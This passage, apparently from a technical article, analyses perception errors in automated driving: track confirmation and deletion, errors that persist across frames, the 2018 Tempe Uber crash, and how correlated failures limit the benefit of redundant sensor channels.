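The sequence cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist has two changes, so its score is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.00096. The steady sequence is about 240 times as probable, so the software keeps "cyclist" throughout.

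To handle uncertain classes, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* runs a pedestrian filter and a bicycle filter side by side for the same object, so it doesn't have to start a new track when the class changes. It does the same for passenger cars and large vehicles, which are hard for detectors to distinguish.

### Confirming and deleting tracks

A new track is usually tentative: the software follows the object but does not yet treat it as real. In September 2025, the documentation for Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker* listed a threshold of three measurements for a confident track in every class, from pedestrians to trailers. A copy from February 2026 does not list it. In both versions, the tracker withholds tentative objects by default and tracks have a lifetime of 1.0 second. Autoware's separate radar tracker also requires three measurements and has the same lifetime.

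Requiring three measurements to confirm a track is looser than the 3-of-5 rule when the track's lifetime is long. If a track can survive for a second without a match, its three measurements may be spread over as much as two seconds. In a single empty place with a ghost rate of 1% per frame, such a rule would confirm about three ghosts an hour if nothing else removed them, compared with one every five hours for the 3-of-5 rule. However, it is better at confirming real objects that the recogniser detects only now and then.

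Withholding tentative tracks also keeps the tracker's first two reports of an object from the planner. Autoware has a setting that publishes tentative tracks. A planner that received them and treated them differently from confirmed tracks could ease off the throttle early and brake firmly only after confirmation.

Some trackers confirm tracks by probability instead of by counting. Autoware's *Tracking Object Merger*, which combines tracks from different sensors, publishes an object when its probability of existence is above 0.6 and removes it below 0.3. The gap between the thresholds keeps an object from repeatedly appearing and disappearing, as it would with a single threshold of 0.6 if its probability fluctuated between 0.55 and 0.65.

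MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, documents a tracker that scores each track by adding up the logarithms of likelihood ratios. Its example deletes a track when the score falls 5 points below its highest value. With a detection probability of 90% and hardly any false alarms, each miss subtracts 2.3 points, the natural logarithm of ten, so three misses in a row delete the track, however old it is. Like a cap on the score, measuring the fall from the maximum prevents a long history of detections from delaying deletion after an object disappears.

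Default settings can also undo the protection that confirmation provides. MathWorks' *Joint Probabilistic Data Association Multi Object Tracker* normally confirms a track only after enough detections, but it does so immediately if the detection already has a known class. That is reasonable if classes come only from a trustworthy source. But a recogniser also assigns classes to its ghosts. If its output went to this tracker without further checks, the tracker would confirm every classified ghost on its first frame.

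*RobMOT* illustrates how much ghost tracks can matter.

A method published in 2024 tests whether a track becomes more certain over time, as a real object's track should. With one lidar detector on the KITTI street-driving dataset, this test improved a common measure of tracking accuracy by 29% and a broader measure by 9%.

Deletion carries the opposite risk. A car at 30 m/s travels 30 m during Autoware's one-second track lifetime, so a ghost that survives that long can cause a lot of needless braking. But deleting tracks quickly would remove a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. While she is hidden, the tracker "coasts", predicting her position without new detections. If the estimate of her speed is off by 1 m/s, the predicted position is off by 1 m after a second, and she may also have stopped or turned.

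The better solution is to count a miss against a track only when the sensor should have detected the object. MathWorks' *Multi-Object Tracker* accepts a list of tracks that are currently detectable, and does not count misses towards deletion for any other track. This matches the odds calculation for a hidden place, where the lack of a detection has a likelihood ratio of 1. The method requires the software to work out correctly what is hidden.

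All these settings interact. For example, a longer lifetime may call for a stricter confirmation rule. Blickfeld, a lidar maker whose tracker also raises and lowers a probability of existence, warns users that the tracker's many parameters make tuning complex.

### Learned memory

A neural network can replace hand-written rules for starting and ending tracks. Motional, a driverless-car company, describes a tracker that does this, and says its network learns when one object hides another and keeps the hidden object's track for longer. This is the company's account of its own product, but the approach addresses a weakness of fixed lifetimes, which end a track after the same time without detections whether it belongs to a hidden pedestrian or came from a false detection.

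Other networks carry information from frame to frame before they report any objects. They typically convert camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid whose cells each hold numbers describing a patch of ground. They store grids from earlier frames, shift them to account for the car's movement and combine them with the new one.

A network with memory can use evidence that an ordinary tracker never receives. Suppose a distant pedestrian scores 0.3 in each of three frames and the cut-off is 0.35. The detector drops her every time, so the tracker has nothing to count. A network with memory can combine the weak signals before it applies a cut-off. It can also estimate speed from the change between frames and fill in an object that is briefly hidden.

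The stored numbers can also carry errors forward. Suppose each update keeps 80% of the old memory and takes the other 20% from the new frame. A frame spoiled by glare makes up 20% of the memory at first, 13% two frames later and 2% after ten, so its share halves about every three frames. A real network mixes frames in a more complicated way, and even a small share of the memory may be enough to change the output.

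In *RCT-AD*, Dey, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to keep bad frames out of the memory. Their network scores each frame's reliability from 0 to 1, using a weighted average of five measures: agreement with the previous frame's grid, average detection confidence, certainty about what each area contains, stability of individual objects, and image quality as judged by exposure and blur.

If a frame's score reaches a threshold, the network stores the frame in memory. Otherwise, it blends the frame with the most reliable stored frame, weighting each by its score. For example, a new frame scoring 0.3 and a stored frame scoring 0.9 get weights of 25% and 75%. The network then scores the result and repeats the blending if the score is still below the threshold. After a set number of failed attempts, it uses the stored frame alone.

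The network reached a mean average precision of 52.9% on the nuScenes dataset, and Dey and colleagues report consistent improvements in detection, motion prediction and planning. Such averages are weak evidence about how long the effects of a single bad frame last.

The method should help with blur and glare, which lower the score, but it is less suited to a confident mistake in a sharp image. Agreement with the previous frame raises the score, so an error in the memory raises the score of later frames that repeat it and lowers the score of correct ones. The network may also detect a pedestrian late if she steps out during a blurred frame, much as a window rule would, because she is absent from the older frame used to repair the blurred one.

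Age also has less influence in Dey and colleagues' design than in a tracker with a half-life. It helps determine which frames the memory discards, but a stored frame's weight in the combined grid depends only on its reliability score, so an old frame can count as much as a new one.

An ordinary tracker placed after a network with memory can also count the same error several times. Suppose one bad frame produces a ghost, and the memory keeps it in the output for three frames. A 3-of-5 rule would accept the ghost. A running probability that multiplies the odds by 18 for each report would rise from a 1% prior to 98%, although all three reports came from one faulty image. Engineers who combine the two need to measure how often the network's errors persist from one frame to the next, and give repeated reports less weight accordingly.

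## Errors that last for many frames

Even a recogniser with no memory of earlier frames can repeat its mistakes, because successive frames are so alike. If a pedestrian is 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, her image grows by only about 5% in a tenth of a second. Her clothes, the background, the light and the network stay the same, and the camera's angle barely changes.

Other things do change, such as camera noise, blur and the exact pixels her outline falls on. These small changes can push the network's score for her across the cut-off if it is already close, so that she flickers in and out of the output. If the score is far below the cut-off, the miss lasts until something larger changes, such as her distance or the background.

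### Neighbouring frames in real video

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured this with image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a picture. They picked one frame from each of 3,139 everyday videos and took up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way). Human reviewers removed any neighbour that looked noticeably different, which typically left about 20. The team then scored each classifier on the chosen frame and on its worst neighbour, so a wrong answer on any neighbour counted as a failure.

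The last column below shows how often all 20 neighbours would be right if each frame were an independent trial.

| Classifier | Right on chosen frame | Right on worst neighbour | If frames were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs | 67.5% | 52.5% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames (different test videos) | 92.9% | 84.7% | 23% |

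Even the best classifier flickered in at least 8% of the videos, getting the chosen frame right but a nearly identical neighbour wrong. But it got all the neighbours right in 85% of videos, far more than the 23% expected if its errors were independent from frame to frame, so its answers in neighbouring frames were strongly correlated.

Detectors also flickered between frames. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision fell from 62.8 to 48.8 when Shankar and colleagues scored it on the worst neighbouring frames. It still fell from 76.6 to 64.2 when they ignored the classes and scored only the boxes, so the network made errors in locating objects as well as in classifying them. The team suspected that video compression might be spoiling some frames, but training the classifiers on noisy, blurred or compressed images did not reduce their drop.

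In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested twelve network designs on video at 15 frames a second to see how likely a classifier that was right on one frame was to be right on a neighbouring frame. The closer two frames were in time, the more likely the classifier was to get both right. According to Shankar's team, the best of these classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

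That figure also gives a rough idea of how long errors last. The most accurate classifier was right on 88.7% of frames. If 3% of those have a wrong neighbour, about 2.7% of all pairs go from right to wrong. Over a long video, about as many must go from wrong to right, or the error rate would keep rising. Since 11.3% of frames were wrong, about a quarter of wrong frames are followed by a right one within 0.3 seconds and three quarters are not. If frames were independent, only 11% of wrong frames would be followed by another wrong one.

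Two frames that look identical to a person can differ greatly in some pixel values. Gu and colleagues compared frames 66 milliseconds apart and found that the largest change in a pixel value within each pair averaged 213, on a scale from 0 to 255. Studies of deliberate attacks typically allow changes of less than 16. This makes it less surprising that a model's answers sometimes flip between frames.

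Both studies used everyday videos and networks that are several years old, so the percentages should not be applied to a current driving system. In both studies, more accurate networks were also generally steadier, so better networks may flicker less. But neither study gives evidence that their remaining errors are independent.

### A two-state model of misses

The simplest way to include this dependence is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The recogniser has two states for a given pedestrian, "detected" and "missed". Let a be the chance that a miss follows a detection, and b the chance that a detection follows a miss. Then

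miss rate = a / (a + b), and average run of misses = 1 / b.

If a recogniser misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and each run of misses lasts ten frames on average, then the chance that a miss follows a detection (a) is about 0.011 and the chance that a detection follows a miss (b) is 0.1. At ten frames a second, the recogniser detects the pedestrian for an average of nine seconds and then misses her for an average of one.

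The first of five given frames is a miss with probability 0.1, and each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, so the chance that all five are misses is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%. If frames were independent, it would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Both models have a 10% miss rate, but five misses in a row are about 6,600 times as likely in the model with long runs.

In the next table, the miss rate stays at 10% and only the average run length changes. The last column assumes ten frames a second and one object to detect at all times.

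| Average run of misses | Five given frames all missed | Runs of 3 seconds or more per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent) | 0.001% | practically none |
| 2 frames | 0.6% | practically none |
| 5 frames | 4.1% | 1 |
| 10 frames | 6.6% | 17 |
| 30 frames | 8.7% | 45 |

Long runs of errors remove most of the benefit of a window rule. With ten-frame runs, the 3-of-5 rule misses the pedestrian 9.8% of the time instead of 0.86%, so it does hardly better than a single frame.

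A running probability can fail more dangerously, by making a tracker almost certain that a pedestrian is absent when she may still be there. With a 90% detection rate and a 5% ghost rate, a tracker that treats frames as independent multiplies the odds that she is there by 0.105 for each silent frame, meaning one with no detection. Starting from even odds, five silent frames reduce the probability that she is there to about 1 in 77,000. But if misses come in ten-frame runs, the correct ratio for all five frames together is 0.066/0.95⁵, or 0.085, which leaves a 7.8% probability that she is there. The first silent frame provides nearly all the evidence, because the next four are likely to be silent whether she is there or not.

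Engineers can estimate a and b by counting frames in labelled video. They find the share of misses among frames that follow a detection, then the share of misses among frames that follow a miss. This requires labels on nearly every frame. Shankar's team could not test detectors on one of their two video collections because it had boxes for only one frame per second, which is too sparse to show whether a miss lasted one frame or ten.

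Runs of errors also make the error rate harder to measure. With a 10% miss rate and misses that come in ten-frame runs, a test needs about 17 times as many frames to estimate the rate as precisely as it could from independent frames, so 10,000 consecutive frames give about the same precision as 590 independent ones.

The chain assumes a miss is equally likely to end in the next frame whether it has lasted one frame or fifty, but a real miss may become more likely to end as the car gets closer and the pedestrian's image grows. The chain also treats all pedestrians alike. A miss rate of 10% could mean the recogniser misses everyone a tenth of the time, or that it misses one person in ten from start to finish. In the second case, the longest misses would last much longer than the chain predicts, and the people missed might share a trait such as dark clothing. Testers should therefore look at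 the longest misses directly as well as at the average.

### One long miss or many short ones

The collision model from Oboril and colleagues counts every frame as a new situation, so it cannot represent these differences. They illustrate the problem with 1,000 consecutive frames. A recogniser that misses an object once, for 500 frames, has the same error rate of 0.5 as one that misses an object 100 times, for five frames each.

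At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, a car travels about 700 m during the 500-frame miss, but only 7 m during each five-frame miss. A tracker could cover each five-frame gap by predicting the object's position, but over 500 frames the prediction would become useless long before the object was detected again.

Their lidar test also hints that misses can last for several frames. Its three severe misses averaged nearly six frames, or just over a second at the dataset's five frames per second. The detector found about 90% of objects, so misses would have averaged 1.1 frames if they were independent from frame to frame. But three misses are too few to show much about how long misses typically last. Oboril and colleagues plan to include duration in a later version of their model, and suggest that its false-alarm branches could also be divided by how long the alarms last.

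### Gaps in simulated driving

Piazzoni and colleagues used the two-state chain to test whether the share of frames with a detection or the length of the gaps affects a car's driving more. They connected version 3.5 of the Apollo driving software to the LGSVL simulator and bypassed Apollo's own perception. Instead, they took the simulator's list of true object positions, removed some objects according to the chain, and passed the rest to Apollo's planner.

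In the car-following tests, the vehicle ahead averaged 7, 10 or 15 m/s. The team varied the share of time in which Apollo received the detection from 0% to 100%. They also varied the average time the chain stayed in one state before switching, up to ten seconds. They ran each case at least 30 times because the gaps in detection were random, and recorded whether the vehicles collided and the smallest distance between them.

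Apollo handled many short gaps in detection better than a few long ones, and detecting the vehicle ahead in more than about 75% of frames brought no further benefit. That vehicle was always in the car's lane, so each new detection made the planner keep its distance, even if the tracker had lost the vehicle in between.

The opposite happened with a crossing pedestrian. Apollo received a detection of her in every frame, but it often failed to link these detections to her earlier positions. As a result, it had no estimate of her speed, and the car did not brake.

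To predict whether a pedestrian beside the lane will enter the car's path, the planner must project her movement forward, which requires her speed. If each position is typically wrong by 0.3 m, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart is typically wrong by 4.2 m/s, three times walking pace. With positions half a second apart, the error falls to about 0.8 m/s. But that requires five consecutive links between frames, and if the tracker loses the link in half of all frames, only about 3% of tracks last that long.

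So a short gap in detection was nearly harmless in one situation, but a short break in the history was dangerous in the other. Even if two perception systems had the same error rate and run lengths, which was safer would depend on what information their errors removed.

Thirty runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 10%. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even when perception made few or no errors, so some of the failures came from the planner.

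### The Tempe crash

Piazzoni's team designed the crossing test to imitate a real accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. ATG's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat.

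The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, reconstructed what the system had recorded. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system classified unknown objects as "Other".

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
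| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

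Radar made the first detection, and the later classifications came from lidar. The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. A tester who counted only missed objects would not find this error, because the system had detected her.

Each change of class disrupted the software's prediction of the object's path. The software normally combined the object's past positions with a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When the class changed, it stopped using those positions. The newly labelled object then had no known movement, and the system often predicted that it would stay where it was. If the label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the goal determined the prediction, which was of a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the lane. In both cases, the system failed to predict that she would walk across the road.

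Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from their observed speed, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was going 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and, judging by the recorded speeds, was roughly 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s², but ATG had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². ATG had also limited the braking's rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact.

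The software did not start emergency braking even then. ATG was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. The delay works like a window rule applied just before braking. It filters out false detections, but it also delays the response to a real object when that object is closest. Here the car travelled 19 m during the delay.

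The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because ATG had designed it not to brake hard when doing so could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was traveling at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The perception errors were only part of what went wrong, but they took away most of the time in which the car itself could have acted.

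ATG resumed testing in December 2018 with several changes:

- The software keeps an object's past positions when its class changes.
- It treats crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even if it can only reduce the force of a crash.
- The braking can build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which ATG had switched off during automated driving, stay on.

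ATG replayed the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The company reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it, which would have prevented the crash. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

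ATG also said that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash. At 25 mph, a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so the system has to react to far fewer distant and uncertain objects.

### Designing for long errors

The stopping distance limits how long a gap in detections can safely last. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, a pedestrian is standing in the road 30 m ahead, and the car can brake at 6 m/s². The car takes 16 m to stop, so it must start braking within the first 14 m, which it covers in one second. If the tracker takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the pedestrian once detections resume, the recogniser can miss her for at most 0.7 seconds, or seven frames at 10 frames per second.

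In the two-state model, 48% of misses last longer than seven frames if the average miss lasts ten, but only 0.8% do if the average is two. A useful requirement would therefore limit how many misses per hour of driving last longer than 0.7 seconds, in addition to limiting the ordinary miss rate. The limit has to be stricter at higher speeds, where the car needs more distance to stop and travels farther during each miss.

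Changes of class need a different remedy, which is to store an object's movement separately from its label. The tracker can then record that something is crossing the road at 1.4 m/s, even if it cannot classify it as a person, a bicycle or a car. The planner can consider one predicted path based on the usual behaviour of the class and another that continues the observed movement. A person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 seconds, however the tracker labels them.

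Keeping an object's history when its class changes has a risk, because the change sometimes means that the tracker has confused two objects. For example, when a cyclist passes a parked car, the tracker may attach the cyclist's speed to the car. The tracker should therefore check whether the new position fits the old movement, and restart the track only if it does not.

A car can also slow down while its perception is uncertain. In Tempe, the class began switching 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 m away. The system recognised the emergency 2.6 seconds later. If the car had slowed gently in between, at 2 m/s², it would by then have been travelling at 33 mph and been 27 m away. If it had then braked without the one-second delay, it could have stopped in about 20 m, even with ATG's original limits on braking.

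This calculation was made with hindsight. Networks' outputs change so often between similar frames that a car that slowed for every change would irritate its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. The planner can avoid most of this slowing by responding only to uncertain objects that could reach the car's path before the car has passed or stopped. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person 10 m from the lane needs about seven seconds to reach it, while a person 2 m away needs less than 1.5 seconds, so an approaching car has reason to slow only for the nearer person.

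## Combining cameras, radar and lidar

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate or decision. The main reason to use it is that one sensor may detect what another keeps missing. If a camera misses a pedestrian for thirty frames in a row because her coat matches the hedge behind her, the next frame will probably not help, but a radar or lidar might, since neither depends on the colour of her coat. The benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

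### What each sensor measures and how it fails

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light from each direction. Of the three sensors, only the camera can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, but software has to infer distance from its images. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, and radar also measures how fast an object is approaching or moving away.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) gives the specifications of a research car that has camera, radar and lidar sensors. At 100 m, one pixel of its camera covers about 6 cm, neighbouring lidar readings are about 35 cm apart, and neighbouring radar readings are about 1.6 m apart.

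| Sensor | Main strength | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fine detail and colour | Low sun, darkness, fog, water or dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Accurate shape and distance | Fog, rain, snow, dirt on the window, very dark surfaces, other lidars |
| Radar | Speed and distance, even in bad weather | Echoes that bounce off several surfaces, irrelevant metal objects, other radars |

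Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of all three sensors by origin. Hardware faults include dead camera pixels and a weakening lidar laser. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor, like most of those in the table. Calibration faults leave a sensor working but, for example, pointing slightly in the wrong direction. An error of one degree shifts everything at 50 m sideways by 0.9 m. Software faults arise in the sensor's firmware and may, for example, cause a radar to deliver an out-of-date list of targets. The team calls the last category "synergistic" because two causes interact, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light.

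The team also released 94 software routines that add such faults to recorded data, most of them at four levels of severity. The team has not matched these levels to measurements from damaged sensors, so tests with the routines can show which faults disrupt a system, but not how often it would fail on the road.

### Where the data come together

In feature fusion, one network receives the data from every sensor. Its early layers process each sensor's data separately, often placing the results on a shared bird's-eye-view grid, and its later layers report objects from the combined results. The network can use evidence that would be too weak to report an object from any one sensor alone. Suppose a pedestrian at dusk leaves a faint trace in both the camera and the lidar data, and each trace multiplies the odds that she is there by 6. If the prior probability is 5%, either trace alone raises it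 to 24%, and a recogniser with a cut-off of 50% would not report her. If the traces are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by 36 and raise the probability to 65%.

Feature fusion needs data that line up in space and time. If the lidar data are a tenth of a second older than the image, a car crossing at 15 m/s appears in two places 1.5 m apart.

In object-list fusion, each sensor has its own recogniser that produces a list of objects, and the software matches the lists much as a tracker matches detections to tracks. For each quantity, it can then rely mostly on the sensor that measures it best. Suppose a camera locates a car with a typical error of 5 m in distance and 0.2 m sideways, while a radar has errors of 0.5 m and 1 m. If the software weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the radar gets 99% of the weight for distance and the camera gets 96% for sideways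 position. The software can also combine the scores on the lists, but it never receives weak signals that a recogniser has discarded.

A third approach is to take a vote among separate channels. A channel is a set of sensors with its own software that interprets the road scene independently of the other channels. In the design that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse, each channel only has to decide whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The channels don't need to agree on the exact position of every object, and engineers can test each one separately. But an unweighted vote discards even more information than an object list, because a marginal decision counts as much as a nearly certain one.

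### Which voting rule reduces misses and which reduces ghosts

Votes between channels follow the same arithmetic as window rules. The table assumes that each channel misses 10% of objects, reports a ghost in 1% of empty places, and makes errors independently of the others.

| Rule for accepting an object | Object missed | Ghost accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 2% |
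| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% |

Accepting a report from any channel reduces misses but adds ghost detections, while requiring all channels to agree does the reverse. Requiring two of three channels to agree reduces both errors. With two channels, there is no majority when they disagree, so the designer must choose which error to reduce.

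A car can require different evidence for different actions. It could ease off the throttle when either channel reports an obstacle, but brake hard at motorway speed only when both report it or one keeps reporting it.

No voting rule removes errors that all the channels share. If a parked van hides 2% of pedestrians from every sensor, and each channel independently misses another 8%, the any-of-three rule misses 2.1% of pedestrians. It would miss 0.1% if all of each channel's 10% miss rate were independent.

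### The two-of-three calculation

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the majority rule to argue that developers can reach, and test for, one safety-critical error per billion hours. Let p be the highest probability that any one of the three channels makes a safety-critical miss in an hour. The majority vote misses a danger only if at least two channels miss it, so

P(vote misses) ≤ P(1 and 2 miss) + P(1 and 3 miss) + P(2 and 3 miss).

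The right-hand side counts the case in which all three miss three times over, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it. If the channels were independent, each of the three terms would be at most p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume something weaker, that the probability of a joint error is at most c times the product of the two single probabilities. Each term is then at most cp², and

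P(vote misses) ≤ 3cp².

The same argument gives 3cp² for ghosts, if p also limits each channel's ghosts. The probability of either error is therefore at most 6cp².

With p = 10⁻⁵, this limit is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹ only if c is at most about 1.7. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not estimate c, but they conclude that testing each channel on the order of 10⁵ hours of data is enough, and that the whole system need not be tested on 10⁹ hours.

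The figure of 10⁵ hours is also slightly low for a single channel. A channel that errs once per 10⁵ hours on average has a 37% chance of making no errors in a test of that length. Testers would need about 3 × 10⁵ hours without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour.

### What a shared cause does

The size of c is easier to judge as the share of one channel's errors that coincide with errors in another channel. That share is c × p. With p = 10⁻⁵ and the same c for every pair of channels and both kinds of error, the formula gives:

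| c | Share of errors that coincide | Limit on the vote's error rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.7 | 1 in 60,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Suppose only one pair of channels has a common cause of failure, and one channel misses 1% of the dangers that the other misses. The probability that both miss the same danger is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is a thousand times the 10⁻¹⁰ expected from independent channels, and a hundred times the target for the whole system.

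If the shared fraction of failures stays at 1%, making each channel ten times more reliable makes joint failures only ten times rarer, rather than the hundred times expected if the channels failed independently.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect few joint errors. Bad weather affects cameras, but radar still works well in it. Radar can react to irrelevant metal objects, which usually don't affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar report ghosts. Since the calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, these would not count as a joint error.

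The argument about fog is only partly convincing. Possenti and colleagues report that fog also shortens a lidar's range and thins out its points, so a lidar can miss objects too. In the simple fog model that their routines use, with visibility of 100 m, a lidar pulse reflected from an object 50 m away returns with about 2% of its clear-air strength. By the same relation, a dark object's contrast in a camera image falls to 14% at that distance, so both sensors could miss a pedestrian.

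Changing conditions can also correlate the errors of channels that are independent in any given weather. Suppose fog covers 1% of driving time, and each channel errs with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour in clear air and 9 × 10⁻⁴ in fog. Each channel's average error probability is then about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability that two channels err together is about 0.01 × (9 × 10⁻⁴)², or 8 × 10⁻⁹, and almost all of it comes from fog. That makes c about 81, so the limit on the vote's error rate is nearly 50 times the target.

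Sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to weather. Channels may share a clock, a power supply, a map or the people who labelled their training images, and an attacker may target several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues warn that the usual assumption that sensor faults are independent may not hold for software, calibration and synergistic faults. After a calibration fault, each sensor can still appear to work when checked alone, even though its data no longer line up with the others'.

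### Do neural networks fail independently?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often networks doing the same task fail together. They use the correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if two networks always fail on the same inputs. For two networks with the same small error rate p,

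P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

At p = 10⁻⁵, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term a thousand times as large as the second. Adding a second network then makes the system only about 100 times more reliable, instead of 100,000 times.

The team trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small colour photographs. In some pairs, both networks learned from the same images, and in others each had its own.

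| Task | Training images | Correlation of errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 91% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Photographs | Separate | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Giving the two networks different designs or different starting values barely changed the correlation between their errors. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation but also made each network slightly less accurate, and for letters the two effects nearly cancelled out. The figures imply that both networks were wrong on the same letter about 6.5% of the time with shared training images and 6.4% with separate ones, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent.

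The networks were most likely to share the mistakes they made confidently. On the eighth of the images where a pair of networks was most confident, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, so if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. On the eighth where the pair was least confident, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Wrong labels in the datasets may explain part of this, since two good networks would both give the right answer and both be counted as wrong.

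To imitate different sensors, the team showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits from different angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.25. At least three of the five were right on 82% of digits, compared with an average of 75% for a single network and the 90% expected if errors were independent. The team also tried to train networks not to share errors. For letters, this brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

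These are toy images, and the networks were wrong on roughly 10–30% of them. As Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments therefore don't provide a value of ρ for a real camera and radar. But the results are good evidence that training networks separately and giving them different designs is not enough to make their errors independent, and that giving them different views helps more.

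The team also calculated that, even on favourable assumptions, directly testing whether an automated car's perception is much safer than a human driver would take about 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent channels would reduce the number to 52 million frames, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

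Developers would also have to show that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. If each channel makes one error per 10⁵ hours, a test of 10⁵ hours will produce about one error in each, which is too few to tell much about how many errors the channels share. To be 95% confident that less than 1% of a channel's errors are shared, testers would need to see about 300 errors in that channel, none of them shared, which would take 30 million hours. They can get weaker evidence sooner by counting how often minor errors coincide, such as misses of a frame or two, but serious errors may have different causes.

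### Does 10⁴ times 10⁴ make 10⁸?

Weast, an engineer at Intel and Mobileye, makes a similar argument for two channels in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020). In his argument, a camera channel and a combined radar and lidar channel each make a safety-relevant error once in 10⁴ hours. He multiplies the two figures and concludes that both channels fail at exactly the same time once in 10⁸ hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it would be 2,000 times safer by his own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours.

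Multiplying two error rates per hour gives a rate per hour squared. Getting a rate per hour requires also multiplying by how long the errors last.

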